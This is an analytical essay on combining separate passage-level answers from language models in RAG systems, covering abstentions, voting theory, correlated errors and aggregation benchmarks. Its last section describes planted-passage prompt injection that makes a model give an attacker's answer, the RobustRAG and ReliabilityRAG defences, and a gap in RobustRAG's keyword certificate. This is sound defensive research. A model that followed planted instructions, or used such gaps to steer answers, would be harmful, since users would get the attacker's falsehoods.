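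Database researchers studied this problem before it arose in language models. In *Modeling truth existence in truth discovery*, Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2015) examined how to combine conflicting sources when, for some questions, no source offers the true answer. Their method estimates how often each source gives no answer, a false answer or a true one. It uses the share of sources that answer a question, and how consistent their answers are, as an early indication of whether any of the answers is true. On three real datasets, it was more accurate than existing methods, both on questions where some source had the true answer and on questions where none did.

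### What correlated passages change

The calculation multiplies the ten passages' probabilities as if the passages were independent. But websites copy one another, so passages often overlap, which weakens the evidence from abstentions. If the nine passages that yielded abstentions were copies of one text, they would count as a single abstention, and confidence in X would be 55%, close to the 60% that results from discarding the abstentions.

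Agreement is even weaker evidence when one passage is a copy of another. In the case with two matching answers and eight abstentions, suppose the second passage that yielded X is a copy of the first. It then adds no evidence, and confidence in X falls from 84% to 17%. A program that discards abstentions and counts votes would record two votes to none whether or not the second passage is a copy.

A bad search can also cause all the abstentions at once. If the user misspells a name, all ten passages may be about someone else, even though the collection contains the answer. Nine abstentions are then still good evidence that the retrieved passages lack the answer, but weak evidence that the collection lacks it, so searching again might be sensible.

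### The swing voter's curse

Political theory offers a good reason to let uninformed voters abstain and then decide by the remaining votes. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives the example of an election between the status quo and an alternative. The alternative is better if its cost is low, but everyone knows there is a 90% chance that the cost is high. At least one voter knows the actual cost, and all the voters want the better option to win.

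The uninformed voters should abstain, even though the status quo is probably better. Their votes for the status quo can change the result only if someone else has voted for the alternative, and the informed voters do that only when the cost is low and the alternative is better. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore changes the result only when it is wrong. With one informed voter and two uninformed ones, the result is always right if the uninformed voters abstain. If they both vote for the status quo, they outvote the informed voter whenever the alternative is better, which is 10% of the time.

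Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general model also includes partisans, who always vote for the same candidate. In this model, an uninformed voter who would be equally happy to vote for either candidate does strictly better by abstaining, even though voting takes no money or effort. In large elections, the winner is almost always the candidate who would have won if everyone had been fully informed. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse*, found an error in the published proof of the result about abstaining and supplied a correct proof.

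This also applies to voters who have some knowledge. *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes a model in which expertise varies by degrees and each voter leans towards one of the options. Many of the less expert still abstain, because the other voters are more likely to vote for the better policy than for the worse one. People also seem to behave this way in practice. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports experiments in which participants adjusted their votes as if they understood the problem, though not completely, and the overall results were close to the theory's predictions.

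A passage about the New Year fireworks is like an uninformed voter on the question of when the bridge opened. If the model had guessed from each of the six passages that gave no date, four matching wrong guesses would have been enough to outvote the three replies of 1932. When the model abstains on those passages, only the passages that contain a date determine the answer, as long as the program does not count the abstentions as votes for "I do not know".

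But this argument depends on some voters being informed. The example guarantees at least one, and the general voting model gives every voter some chance of knowing the truth. When no passage contains the answer, no voter is informed, and the only replies left after discarding abstentions are mistakes. The voting model also assumes that voters know whether they are informed, whereas the language model that misread the start of construction as the opening date answered 1923 when it should have abstained.

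The theory also assumes that the better-informed voters decide the election. In the television example, reliable sources abstained because they had no documents on the question, which left two weak sources to outvote a good one.

### Jury theorems that allow abstention

*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends Condorcet's theorem to voters who learn how reliable they are. Each voter has a fixed probability of being right but does not know it at first. After each of a series of practice tasks, the voter learns whether its choice was right and updates its estimate of that probability. In the final round, it votes only if it is sufficiently confident that it does better than chance. An abstention counts as zero, so the result depends only on the votes cast.

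For example, an agent that started with no opinion and then got three practice tasks right and two wrong would be about 65% confident that it is better than chance. It would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

Karge proves a lower bound on the probability that the majority is right. This probability approaches 1 as agents are added, as long as their average reliability stays above one half and the threshold for voting does not exclude nearly all the competent ones. In simulations where half of the agents were right 35% of the time and the other half 75%, letting agents abstain gave better results than making them all vote. A simple calculation suggests why. If 50 such agents all vote, the majority is right about 73% of the time, but if only the better 25 vote, it is right more than 99% of the time. But when Karge made the threshold very strict, even good agents stopped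 voting and the results got worse.

These results support discarding abstentions if a system abstains when its answers would be least reliable. But a RAG system rarely has the feedback the theorem requires, because nobody tells the model after each passage whether its answer was right. In addition, Karge's agents abstain because they are unreliable in general, while a language model usually abstains because one passage lacks the answer.

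The theorem also assumes exactly two options, one of which is right. Karge considers collective hallucination, where a majority accepts a false claim, but there agents can vote to reject the claim, which counts as evidence against it in a way that abstaining does not. A RAG system that discards every "I do not know" gives the model no way to vote against answering.

### Copies of one model

Karge assumes that the agents' errors are independent and leaves correlated ones to future work. This assumption is especially doubtful when the voters are copies of one language model. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

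N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. All N votes count in full if ρ is 0, but together they count as a single vote if ρ is 1. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 votes. It also rejects prompting each attempt to use a different strategy as a remedy.

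Measured correlations can be much higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for numerical estimates and collected 2.51 million answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. On any one question, the answers varied independently around the model's usual answer, but averaging cannot correct the error in that usual answer.

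Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining their votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

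In these experiments, every voter answered the same question from the same material. Copies of a model that read different passages should share fewer errors from misreading a particular text, but they would still share errors from the model's memory or from misunderstanding the question. If the model wrongly remembers that the bridge opened in 1930, it may give that date for several irrelevant passages.

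The ten-passage example can include this kind of error. Suppose the model gives the same answer, rather than a random one, every time it guesses from an irrelevant passage. With two matching answers and eight abstentions, confidence in X then drops from 84% to 36%, even if the passages are independent. With one answer and nine abstentions, confidence stays at 13%, because no other answer agrees with it.

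Shared errors also affect how many votes a system should require. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that such errors keep majority voting's error rate above a minimum, however many voters are added, and can change which voting threshold works best. They tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 models. Their theory explained 96.7% of the variation in the committees' losses when it allowed for correlated errors, compared with 84.0% when it assumed independent errors. A designer deciding whether to require two or three matching answers should therefore test the system on questions with and without an answer in the documents.

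## Accuracy when most passages are irrelevant

The most direct test of discarding would combine the same partial answers with and without the abstentions and compare the accuracy. Researchers have mostly tested related steps instead, such as how a program chooses among the remaining answers or whether it replaces a source that yielded nothing. Their results show how well whole systems work when most passages are irrelevant, but readers can only infer how much discarding contributes.

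*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces errors on long texts to three causes: facts in different chunks that depend on one another, model confusion that grows with input length, and mistakes in combining the partial results. Reading in chunks reduces the confusion, but it can separate facts that belong together, and it adds a combining step that can go wrong. On this account, discarding "I do not know" answers should work well when one chunk contains the whole answer and the others contain nothing useful.

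### Choosing among the remaining answers

Nautiyal and colleagues tested the case where most passages are irrelevant. Their software splits a document into chunks, queries a model on each one, drops the empty answers and selects one of the rest. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, all with documents of more than 8,000 tokens, and limited the chunks to 6,000 tokens, which gave three or four per document. They also used 400 questions from HotpotQA with chunks of at most 256 tokens, about eight per document. Their extractive reader, a small model of a type dating from 2019, returned nothing for 52% to 85% of the chunks, depending on the question set.

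Nautiyal and colleagues compared six ways of selecting an answer. The simplest takes the first non-empty answer in document order, and another takes the answer with the highest reader confidence. The other four compare each answer with the question. BM25 and TF-IDF score shared words, giving rare ones more weight, an embedding model compares the two texts as vectors, and a cross-encoder processes the question and answer together and scores the pair. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right. Its last row is an upper limit, which they found by using the reference answer to pick the best candidate.

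| Selection method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First non-empty answer | 22.4 | 45.4 | 21.8 |
| Reader's confidence | 20.8 | 47.4 | 22.8 |
| BM25 | 21.8 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| TF-IDF | 20.4 | 44.8 | 21.8 |
| Embedding | 18.8 | 45.2 | 22.2 |
| Cross-encoder | 19.6 | 45.2 | 22.5 |
| Random non-empty answer | 18.8 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Last non-empty answer | 14.0 | 40.8 | 20.0 |
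| Best possible choice | 25.6 | 56.2 | 27.8 |

None of the four methods that compare answers with the question reliably beat taking the first non-empty answer, and on Natural Questions the embedding model and the cross-encoder did significantly worse. A short answer such as a date rarely shares words with the question, so BM25 and TF-IDF gave every candidate the same score on 79% to 90% of the questions with several candidates. In those cases, the program used document order to choose an answer.

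Choosing at random among the remaining answers was right on about three quarters of the questions for which any chunk had yielded the right answer. Few candidates often remain once the program has dropped the empty answers, and in each set roughly a third of the questions had exactly one. This supports Nautiyal and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy depends mostly on the reader's abstentions and much less on the selection method.

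Every method in the table starts from the same non-empty answers, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of discarding empty ones. If first chunks yield empty answers as often as other chunks do, a program that returned only the first chunk's answer would return nothing for roughly 52% of the questions in Natural Questions. Discarding empty answers would reduce this to 22%, the share of questions for which every chunk yields an empty answer.

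### Position in the document

The first non-empty answer might also do well because Wikipedia articles, the source of all three question sets, tend to give important facts early. Nautiyal and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, where they joined ten paragraphs into each document and the paragraph with the answer came first only 10% of the time. No method significantly beat the first non-empty answer there either, so they ruled out position as the explanation.

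Position seems to have some effect, judging by the reported figures. If it had none, the first and last answers should be right about equally often. The gap between them is only 1.8 points on HotpotQA, but it is 8.4 points on Natural Questions. Abstentions seem to make every selection method work reasonably well, and the first answer seems to have an extra advantage in ordinary articles.

Nautiyal and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a generative model from 2025, on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and the same 400 from HotpotQA. This model left far fewer questions without any candidate than the extractive reader did, and it more often gave the program at least two candidates to choose from. On the 70 Natural Questions with at least two candidates, the first answer was right 40.0% of the time, the embedding model's choice 22.9% and the cross-encoder's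 18.6%. On the 181 such questions from HotpotQA, the first answer was at least 12 points more accurate than the methods that compare answers with the question, even though position gives little help there. Perhaps these methods do harm because they favour replies that repeat the question over replies that answer it.

A better method could still improve accuracy. On TriviaQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, the first answer was right 59.0% of the time, while the best possible choice would have been right 68.0%. None of the six methods counts how many chunks yielded the same answer, so the experiment did not test majority voting. Voting might add little within a single document, where often only one chunk states the fact.

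### Turning unsupported answers into abstentions

Taking the first answer works only if the model abstains on irrelevant chunks, and weaker models often fail to. Hwang and colleagues use an AlignScore filter to catch these failures. A small model first merges the question and the reply into a statement. For the bridge question and the reply "1932", the statement would be "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". AlignScore then scores the statement against the retrieved documents, and the filter treats any reply scoring below 0.1 as an abstention. Hwang and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work on news articles.

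They tested the filter with Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, on TriviaQA.

| Documents | Reply | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Abstention | 50.9% | 91.2% |
| Irrelevant | Right but unsupported | 26.1% | 4.2% |
| Irrelevant | Hallucination | 22.9% | 4.5% |
| Contain the answer | Abstention | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Contain the answer | Right | 96.4% | 94.3% |

For every 100 questions with irrelevant documents, the filter removed 22 right answers and 18 hallucinations. The right answers came from the model's memory, but Hwang and colleagues' system needs replies that reflect what each source contains, because it uses them to estimate how reliable the sources are. If the only aim is to answer the question, the filter seems harmful, since it removes more right answers than hallucinations.

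The estimation needs no human fact-checkers. The system puts 200 questions to every source and starts by giving all sources equal weight. For each question, it takes the answer with the most weight behind it as provisionally right. It then calculates

estimated reliability = (questions on which the source's answer matched the winner) / (questions on which the source gave an answer)

The system turns these estimates into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights stop changing. Abstentions count in neither number, so a source is not penalized for having no documents on a question. But every unsupported answer counts, so if the model reads irrelevant documents from a bad source and answers correctly from memory, the source gets credit for the answer.

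Hwang and colleagues built a test to expose this problem. Four of its five sources gave false information 90% of the time and had relevant documents for only 10% of questions. The fifth was right 90% of the time and covered 60% of questions. Without the filter, the system gave the bad sources too much weight, and its accuracy was 0.490. The filter raised accuracy to 0.537, almost as high as the 0.541 the system reached when given each source's true reliability.

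The reply rates from the filter test help explain the difference. If they also apply here, then without the filter, the model was reading irrelevant documents when it gave about 82% of the answers credited to the bad sources. The filter lowers that share to about 48%.

This gain came under extreme conditions, and the filtered system still did worse than the model's memory. In Hwang and colleagues' other TriviaQA runs, the same model answered 62.1% of questions correctly with no documents. The one good source had a true document for only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of questions, and a system that discards every unsupported answer can hardly do better than that. A designer who wants the most correct answers, regardless of where they come from, might prefer to fall back on the model's memory when the sources fail.

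The filter also makes less difference with better models. Before filtering, GPT-4o-mini, another 2024 model, abstained on 87.8% of TriviaQA questions with irrelevant documents, compared with 50.9% for Llama 3 8B. The filter raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to 96.8%. On Natural Questions, it raised the rate only from 92.8% to 95.1%.

### Replacing a source that has nothing

When one source abstains, a system with many sources can query another. Hwang and colleagues' system queries sources in order, starting with the most reliable, until four have returned an answer. They compared this with querying only the four most reliable sources, whether or not those have anything relevant. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions.

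| Number of sources | Four most reliable | First four that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.768 |

Each source has documents on 60% of questions, so on average only 2.4 of the four most reliable sources have documents on a given question. On 2.6% of questions, none of the four does. Continuing down the reliability ranking brings the number of answers back up to four. With five sources, only one is spare, and the gain is under one point.

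The table therefore measures the benefit of replacing abstentions, not of leaving them out of the vote, since the system presumably leaves them out under both rules. A system with no more sources to query cannot replace abstentions, so it does not get the benefit reflected in the right-hand column. For example, if a search returned ten passages and the program discards six abstentions, it has only four answers left.

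Replacement also takes more model calls. With 1,000 sources, the system averaged 8.7 calls per question, compared with four for the simpler rule. Beyond a certain point, adding more answers also stops helping. GPT-4o-mini with the filter was right 75.5% of the time when given factual documents from a single source, compared with 76.8% for a vote among four highly reliable sources. Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes when given paraphrases of the same facts.

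Hwang and colleagues also compared reading passages separately with putting them all in one prompt. They used Llama 3 8B and HotpotQA questions that a single passage can answer. In the mildest version of the test, eight of the nine sources were right 90% of the time and one was wrong 90% of the time.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 0.612 | 0.868 | 0.740 |
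| One answer per source, equal votes | 0.740 | 0.914 | 0.744 |
| One answer per source, weighted votes | 0.737 | 0.913 | 0.745 |

Separate reading with abstentions discarded was clearly better than the single prompt on two of the three sets. But it used three documents from each of the nine sources, while the single prompt contained only ten documents in total, which might account for part of the gain. Weighting the votes made no difference here because nearly all the sources were good.

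### Hundreds of chunks with no information

Zhou and colleagues designed LLM×MapReduce for very long documents, where almost every chunk is irrelevant to a given question. For each chunk, the model writes down the relevant facts, its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score out of five. If the chunk is irrelevant, the answer is "NO INFORMATION", which the later stages ignore. When the remaining replies are too long for one prompt, the model condenses them in groups. In a final call, the model reads what is left and writes the answer, settling conflicts itself rather than relying on a program to count votes.

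Confidence scores from different chunks are comparable only if the model applies the same standard to each. The prompt therefore includes a scored example about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that Jerry can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0.

The fairest way to measure the method's benefit is to compare the same model with and without it. Qwen2-72B, from 2024, averaged 54.74 when given the inputs in one prompt and 65.97 with LLM×MapReduce. About 70% of that gain came from a single task, looking up an isolated item, on which the score rose from 29.0 to 98.8. Scores on ordinary questions rose much less, from 22.0 to 23.1 on open questions about English texts and from 81.7 to 83.8 on multiple-choice questions.

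Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, this time using Llama 3 70B. Without the confidence examples, the average on English-language tasks fell from 41.2 to 39.2. Removing the four-part format as well lowered it to 25.9. This second change may have removed the "NO INFORMATION" rule, which is part of the format, but it also removed the extracted facts and the reasoning. Neither result isolates the effect of ignoring chunks with no information.

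In *DISCO*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran LLM×MapReduce with two models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, as a comparison for their own system. One of their benchmarks, RULER-QA, hides the facts for each question in up to a million tokens of text. They compared LLM×MapReduce with ordinary retrieval, which put the 16 best-matching 256-token chunks into one prompt. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

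| Length of text | LLM×MapReduce | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens | 75.3% | 52.4% |
| 512,000 tokens | 73.2% | 33.5% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 72.4% | 10.9% |

LLM×MapReduce used chunks of 4,096 tokens, so as the texts grew, the number of chunks rose from about 64 to about 250. Nearly all the added chunks were irrelevant, yet accuracy fell by only three points. With Qwen3-14B it barely changed, from 75.6% on the shortest texts to 75.5% on the longest. This is good indirect evidence for discarding, because a system that counted abstentions as votes, or passed on a guess from every chunk, would presumably have become much less accurate. Ordinary retrieval failed for a different reason, because its search step increasingly missed the right chunks.

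Chen and colleagues got a different result on natural texts, using two question-answering tasks from the benchmark on which Zhou and colleagues had reported their gains. LLM×MapReduce scored 45.1 with the smaller model and 48.8 with the larger one, while a single prompt scored 57.9 and 63.3, even though Chen and colleagues had to cut text from the middle of the longest documents to make them fit. Chen and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own system was better, but they ran LLM×MapReduce from its official code. Newer models seem to use long prompts well enough to remove much of the advantage that reading text in separate pieces had in 2024.

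Discarding can still be worthwhile because it saves money. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a small model on the user's computer reads the chunks and a large model in the cloud reads only the replies. The large model writes a program that pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as to extract a company's 2015 revenue and to abstain if the figure is missing. The system discards every abstention. If the remaining replies do not settle the question, the large model sends another round of instructions.

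On financial, medical and scientific questions, this system was right 70.9% of the time with Llama 8B as the small model and GPT-4o as the large one. GPT-4o was right 72.4% of the time when it read everything itself, but this cost more than five times as much. Llama 8B alone was right 44.4% of the time. Narayan and colleagues varied the number of instructions, the chunk size and the number of rounds, but they discarded abstentions in every version. Cutting the chunks from 100 pages to five raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but the cloud model read 2.4 times as many tokens because more information reached it.

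### Facts spread over several passages

Discarding abstentions does the most harm when no single passage answers the question. Suppose a user asks who was premier of New South Wales when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One passage gives the opening date, March 1932, and another lists Jack Lang as premier from 1930 to May 1932. A reader with both passages can answer, but a model given only one of them should reply "I do not know". Both abstentions are correct, but discarding them also discards all the evidence the program had. If the model guesses a name from a third passage, that guess becomes the final answer.

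On HotpotQA, accuracy was 34.6% when the model answered from separate chunks and 55.1% when it answered from one prompt. Nautiyal and colleagues compared the two methods on only 136 questions because they reached a usage limit, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens before they were split, so the result exaggerates the loss in a typical system.

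The model abstained on every chunk for 18% of the questions in the full HotpotQA set, which explains only part of that loss. If the single prompt is as accurate on these questions as on the others, they account for about 10 of the 20 points. The rest of the loss comes from questions where the model gave an answer for at least one chunk and the program chose a wrong one. Apparently, the model can guess when a chunk contains only half of the evidence, although it should abstain.

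Having the model read all the passages together avoids this problem. In *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, Xie and Sun (2026) had three copies of Llama 3.1 8B each write a search query. Each copy then read the combined results, and the system returned the majority answer, with no abstention step. Compared with one search and one reply, this changed accuracy by about a percentage point or less on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Accuracy rose from 14.8% to 28.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require facts from several places, and from 25.8% to 29.8% on HotpotQA. The extra searches probably contributed more to these gains than the voting did, but they could help only because each copy saw all the results at once.

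Larger chunks separate fewer facts, but they do not always improve the result. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 page images from documents of 100 pages or more. The service merges and shrinks the images when a request exceeds 100 pages, and they tested whether this caused the low scores on long documents. On 817 questions, one request for the whole document scored 0.204, and chunks of up to 100 pages with a final combining step scored 0.193, effectively a tie. Ak and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to evidence being split across chunks. However, the documents averaged only 121 pages, so most produced just two chunks, and the model still had to read very long inputs.

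A system can still read passages separately if it breaks the question into simple lookups, such as a person's date of birth. In Chen and colleagues' system, one model writes the lookups and other models search the passages for the answers. The first model then combines the facts and can send out more lookups. In the premier example, the lookups would be for the bridge's opening date and then for the premier in March 1932. Each lookup has its answer in a single passage, so the program can safely ignore passages without one. With the two Qwen3 models, this system scored 60.7 and 64.7 on the natural texts, compared with 45.1 and 48.8 for LLM×MapReduce.

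### False abstentions and the filter's threshold

Discarding also lowers accuracy when the model or a filter abstains on a passage that contains the answer. Hwang and colleagues measured this loss at different thresholds for their filter. A higher threshold requires more support from the documents before the system accepts an answer. The loss was greatest on HotpotQA, and the results for Llama 3 8B are shown here.

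| Threshold | Abstentions, irrelevant documents | Abstentions, documents with the answer | Right answers, documents with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 59.2% | 0.3% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 9.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 20.9% | 66.9% |
| 0.8 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 58.7% |

On TriviaQA, the highest threshold raised false abstentions to only 13.4%, so a threshold that suits one set of questions may be too strict for another.

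The damage from wrongly abstaining depends on how many passages contain the answer. If the system abstains on 31% of such passages, each independently, it loses the answer 31% of the time when one passage contains it, but only 3% when three do. The actual figure for three passages is probably higher, because the filter tends to reject similarly worded passages together.

Suppose a search returns ten passages and only one contains the answer. At the rates in Hwang and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B without the filter would give an average of 2.5 hallucinated answers from the nine irrelevant passages and have an 83% chance of giving the right answer from the relevant one. A filter threshold of 0.1 cuts the average number of hallucinated answers to 0.7 and the chance of the right answer to 76%, which is clearly worthwhile. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the hallucinated answers further, to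 about 0.3, but lowers the chance of the right answer to 59%.

The choice is less obvious with GPT-4o-mini. Without the filter, it gives 0.6 hallucinated answers from the nine irrelevant passages and has an 86% chance of finding the right answer in the relevant one. A threshold of 0.1 reduces these figures to 0.3 and 79%. The filter removes about as many right answers as it did with the weaker model but far fewer hallucinations. Models that abstain even more reliably may work better without it, though Hwang and colleagues tested none newer than 2024.

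## Resistance to planted passages

The misleading passages described so far were accidents, such as an unreliable source or a date that the model misread. An attacker can also plant one by publishing a web page or editing a document that the search will fetch. A planted passage may state a falsehood, or it may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. When all the passages share one prompt, a single planted passage is often enough to change the answer. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset, with ten passages per question. After they planted one passage containing instructions, Llama 2 7B gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions and the right answer to 1%. Without the attack, it had been right on 61%.

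When the model reads each passage separately, a planted passage can change only its own reply, and the aggregation step has to stop that reply from deciding the answer. Abstentions help because guesses from irrelevant passages would divide the honest passages' replies among different answers. But each honest passage that yields an abstention leaves one fewer reply to oppose the planted one. Discarding abstentions mostly removes honest replies, since an attacker who wants a particular answer will write a passage that yields it.

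### Keywords and a moving threshold

Xiang and colleagues call their defence RobustRAG. It does not use a plain majority vote, because a program would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. It works on keywords instead:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, with the instruction to say "I don't know" if it finds no relevant information.
2. The program skips replies that contain this phrase and counts the others. This count is n.
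3. It extracts the keywords from each remaining reply and counts how many replies contain each one. Repeating a word within one reply has no effect.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β).
5. The model answers the question again, using only the surviving keywords in alphabetical order.

The threshold μ is a share α of the n replies that are not abstentions, up to a fixed limit β. Xiang and colleagues included αn so that the program would not filter out every keyword when few passages yield an answer. For short answers, the first version of their paper set α to 0.3 and β to 3, and a later revision lowered α to 0.2. The table shows how many replies must share a keyword under these settings.

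| Replies that are not abstentions | Needed with α = 0.3 | Needed with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 10 | 3 | 2 |

With α = 0.3 and ten answers, a keyword needs three occurrences, so one planted passage cannot get its keyword into the final prompt. If discarding abstentions leaves two answers, one from an honest passage and one from the planted passage, a single occurrence is enough and both keywords enter the prompt. The model must then choose between them, and the prompt does not include the counts. If all nine honest passages produce abstentions, the planted keyword is the only one left and will probably become the answer.

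The threshold falls only because n excludes abstentions. If n were always ten, the program would require three occurrences on every question, and no single planted passage could introduce a keyword. But the system would also lose the right answer whenever only one or two passages gave it. Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied α and β. Higher thresholds blocked more malicious keywords but also removed more useful ones.

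### Adding up probabilities

A second version of RobustRAG starts by dropping each passage for which the model is at least 99% likely to write "I don't know". For each remaining passage, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token. The program adds up each token's probabilities across passages, chooses the token with the highest total and repeats until the answer is complete. A single passage can add at most 1 to any total, so it cannot overcome a lead of more than 1.

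This version has an extra safeguard for longer texts. If the two leading tokens have similar totals, the program uses the token the model would choose without any passages, because the attacker cannot influence that choice.

The 99% cut-off removes only passages on which the model is almost certain to abstain. Passages with less certain abstentions stay and count as votes against answering. For example, if the model is 80% likely to abstain on a passage, that passage adds at least 0.8 to the total for the first token of "I don't know".

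This may partly explain why the two versions fail differently. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA and one planted passage containing instructions, the keyword version gave the right answer to 72% of questions and the attacker's answer to 15%. The probability version gave the right answer to 57% and the attacker's to 5%. It gave neither answer to at least 38% of questions, compared with 13% for the keyword version. Xiang and colleagues do not report how many of those replies were abstentions.

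### Certifiable accuracy

A test against known attacks cannot rule out that a better attack would succeed. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report certifiable accuracy, the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly whatever the planted passages say and wherever they rank, up to a fixed number of them. The attacker may know the question, the model and every detail of the defence. For each question, the certified score is

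τ = min M(r, a), over every response r that the attacker could cause

Here a is the reference answer, and M is 1 if the response contains a and 0 otherwise. This scoring is lenient because a reply that gives both the right date and the attacker's date counts as correct.

The calculation is simplest for a vote among fixed options. One planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the top ten and can add one vote to the runner-up. The leading answer is therefore safe if it leads by at least two among the nine remaining passages. In the bridge example, 1932 has three votes, 1923 has one, and six passages yield abstentions. If the passage that drops out had yielded an abstention, the lead is still two and 1932 is safe. If it had yielded 1932, the lead falls to one, so the attacker can force a tie and 1932 is no longer guaranteed to win.

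For keywords, the procedure must account for both what the planted passage might add and how it might change the threshold. Suppose α is 0.3 and the planted passage replaces one that yielded an abstention. The other nine passages yield 1932 three times, 1923 once and an abstention five times.

- If the planted passage also yields an abstention, n is 4 and μ is 1.2. Only 1932 survives.
- If it yields an answer, n is 5 and μ is 1.5. 1932 still survives, and 1923 survives if the planted passage repeats it. A new date has only one occurrence and does not survive.

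The final prompt can therefore contain either 1932 alone or both dates. The procedure runs the model on both prompts and certifies the question only if the model gets both right. The table gives the percentages for one planted passage among ten.

| Model and version | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
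| Mistral 7B, keywords | 71 | 38 | 61 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B, probabilities | 62 | 37 | 62 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64 | 34 | 56 | 31 |
| Llama 2 7B, probabilities | 61 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the margin of error is roughly ten points. The certified figures are far below the 72% that the keyword version with Mistral 7B achieved under actual attack, because a question is not certified if any conceivable passage could change the answer. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the program can count votes, Mistral 7B had a certified accuracy of 71%. Much of the difficulty with open questions therefore seems to come from comparing free text.

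Certified accuracy fell as the number of planted passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten retrieved passages were planted. Retrieving more passages raised certified accuracy, but helped less beyond ten because lower-ranked passages contain less relevant information. Xiang and colleagues say that a robust answer is possible only if the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. Passages that lead the model to abstain don't count towards this condition.

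The keyword certificate also has a gap when few honest passages yield an answer. The procedure printed in the paper checks which keywords from honest replies the attacker could push over the threshold. It leaves out keywords that appear in no honest reply, which is safe only if the threshold is higher than the number of planted passages. With α = 0.2 and at most four honest answers, one planted answer brings n to five or less, so the threshold is 1 or less and any word the attacker chooses passes. In the bridge example, a new date would reach the final prompt. A sound procedure must treat such questions as uncertified. The printed version lacks this check, although the program that produced the figures may include it.

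### The largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that compares whole answers and uses the search ranking. It also starts by having the model answer from each document separately. A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. If this is at least 0.5, the program links the two documents in a graph. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no links between them, preferring the set with higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. Finally, the model answers the question from the documents in that set, all in one prompt.

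If three genuine documents yield 1932 and a planted one yields 1923, the planted document contradicts the other three. The largest consistent set contains the three genuine documents, and only these go into the final prompt. The prompt includes them in full, so the model loses less information than it would with RobustRAG's keywords. But the model also processes them together, so a planted document that gets into the chosen set can influence how it uses the others.

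Shen and colleagues compared the two defences on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with ten documents per question. They planted instructions in either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their method, the keyword version of RobustRAG and an undefended single prompt.

| Model and method | No attack | Highest-ranked planted | Lowest-ranked planted |
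|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, single prompt | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, single prompt | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
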